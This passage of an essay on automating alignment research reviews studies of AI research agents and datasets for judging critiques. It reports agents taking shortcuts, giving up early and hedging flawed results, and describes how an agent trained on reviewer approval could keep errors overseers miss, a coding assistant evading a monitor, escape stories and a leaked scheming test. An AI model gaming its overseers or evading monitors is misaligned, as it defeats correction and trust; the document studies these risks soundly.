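One reason was that the agents gave up too early on their best ideas. In the work on tables, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Someone judging an alignment proposal would make the same mistake if they refuted three failure stories and declared the proposal safe. In the work on personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

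The agents' response to criticism is even more relevant. They could ask AI reviewers for comments, and those reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the most serious ones. But the reviewers listed the serious objections alongside many small ones, and according to Kirgis and colleagues the agents treated them all as similarly important. A learner who worries as much about neopentane as about a change in the laws of physics makes the same mistake. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have started again with better data, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

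The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but this doesn't show that the AI reviewers had the judgement the agents lacked. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to learn whether the reviewers can tell them from bad ones.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better. They disagree about whether the agents lacked judgement or creativity, or simply failed to revise their early beliefs.

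Kirgis and colleagues also asked a group of collaborators beforehand how the agents would fail. Ten of twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Nine of eleven expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but that didn't happen. These forecasts were failure stories about AI agents doing research, and people who work on AI judged them with mixed success even a short time ahead.

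### When a person has to do the marking

The reviewers in that study had spent months on the same questions and had experimental results of their own. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, in which neither experiments nor proofs settle much. He classifies research by the tools available for checking it. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations. Carlsmith hopes to automate the checkable research first and then use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging about the first step but provide little evidence about the second.

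*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains how the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a more capable one. If developers train an agent on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice and may keep the ones they miss. The clean-record story describes the same problem, with a coding assistant instead of a research agent and a monitor instead of human reviewers.

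An agent may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, the agent puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which reveals the test to the model taking it.

People can also make errors when they combine results that are individually sound. Ten papers that rest on the same doubtful assumption can all be misleading at once, much as a single bug could expose all seven of Amber's keys. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because copies of one model share the same training and so make many of the same errors.

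Human researchers make errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, and physicists gave it up only after experiments and Einstein's theory. Alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction, since the experiment that exposes their error may be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must learn to make these judgements well the first time. Developers could train them on related tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into easier ones. But someone still has to judge whether the skill carried over in the first case, and how much each part should count in the second.

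This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors AI systems make in research today are relatively easy to catch. But it shows why more human feedback may not be enough. A person can often check a flaw that an agent points out in a proposal, but has much less to check when the agent reports that nothing is missing.

### Learning from other people's ratings

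*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes models trained on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair researchers had cited more. Citations are a written trace of a community's judgement, so this is a direct attempt to get from text some of what Collins thinks requires membership in the community. But citations measure attention, so a model trained this way could learn which failure stories are fashionable, and no one could tell from the citations that a popular story was wrong.

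*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) comes closer to apprenticeship by adapting a model to one person's preferences among research proposals. In a test with seven real researchers, the model learned from 15 of each person's comparisons and then predicted 10 more. Under the strict scoring, a prediction counted only if the model preferred the same proposal whichever one it read first. The researchers don't have to agree with one another, because the model is judged against each person's own choices. But with ten predictions per person, one lucky guess makes a large difference to the score. A model that succeeds will also have learned that person's mistakes.

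*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is the closest match to judging failure stories. It contains 951 critiques of positions on AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on several scales, including whether its claims were correct, whether it attacked something central to the position, and how well the attack succeeded. A failure story is a critique of an alignment proposal, so these scales could distinguish the two stories about the coding assistant. The escape story would score low on centrality and the clean-record story would score high.

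The raters agreed fairly well. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. The dataset's creators estimated from this agreement that even an excellent model could reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' average rating, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring 0.85 gives 0.72, so such a model would still fail to account for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

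That level of agreement is impressive for philosophy and AI safety. Kirgis and colleagues report that when the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. But the raters of the conceptual arguments followed a detailed rubric, discussed their large disagreements and then revised their ratings. For an early version of the dataset, one person rated the vast majority of the critiques and three others cross-checked part of the work. Collins would expect shared judgement to develop in a small group that discusses its disagreements. Another group of experts might have agreed just as well among themselves but rated the arguments differently.

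More capable models also do better on this dataset, which suggests that they pick up some of the raters' standards without special training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* asks whether developers can use the ratings to improve models' conceptual reasoning as well as measure it. If they can, a model might learn to list the one serious objection first, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do.

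It would not necessarily learn how likely a failure is. The scales measure how well a critique weakens a position, and Christiano and Yudkowsky could give a failure story the same marks on every scale but disagree about whether it describes an edge case or the default outcome.
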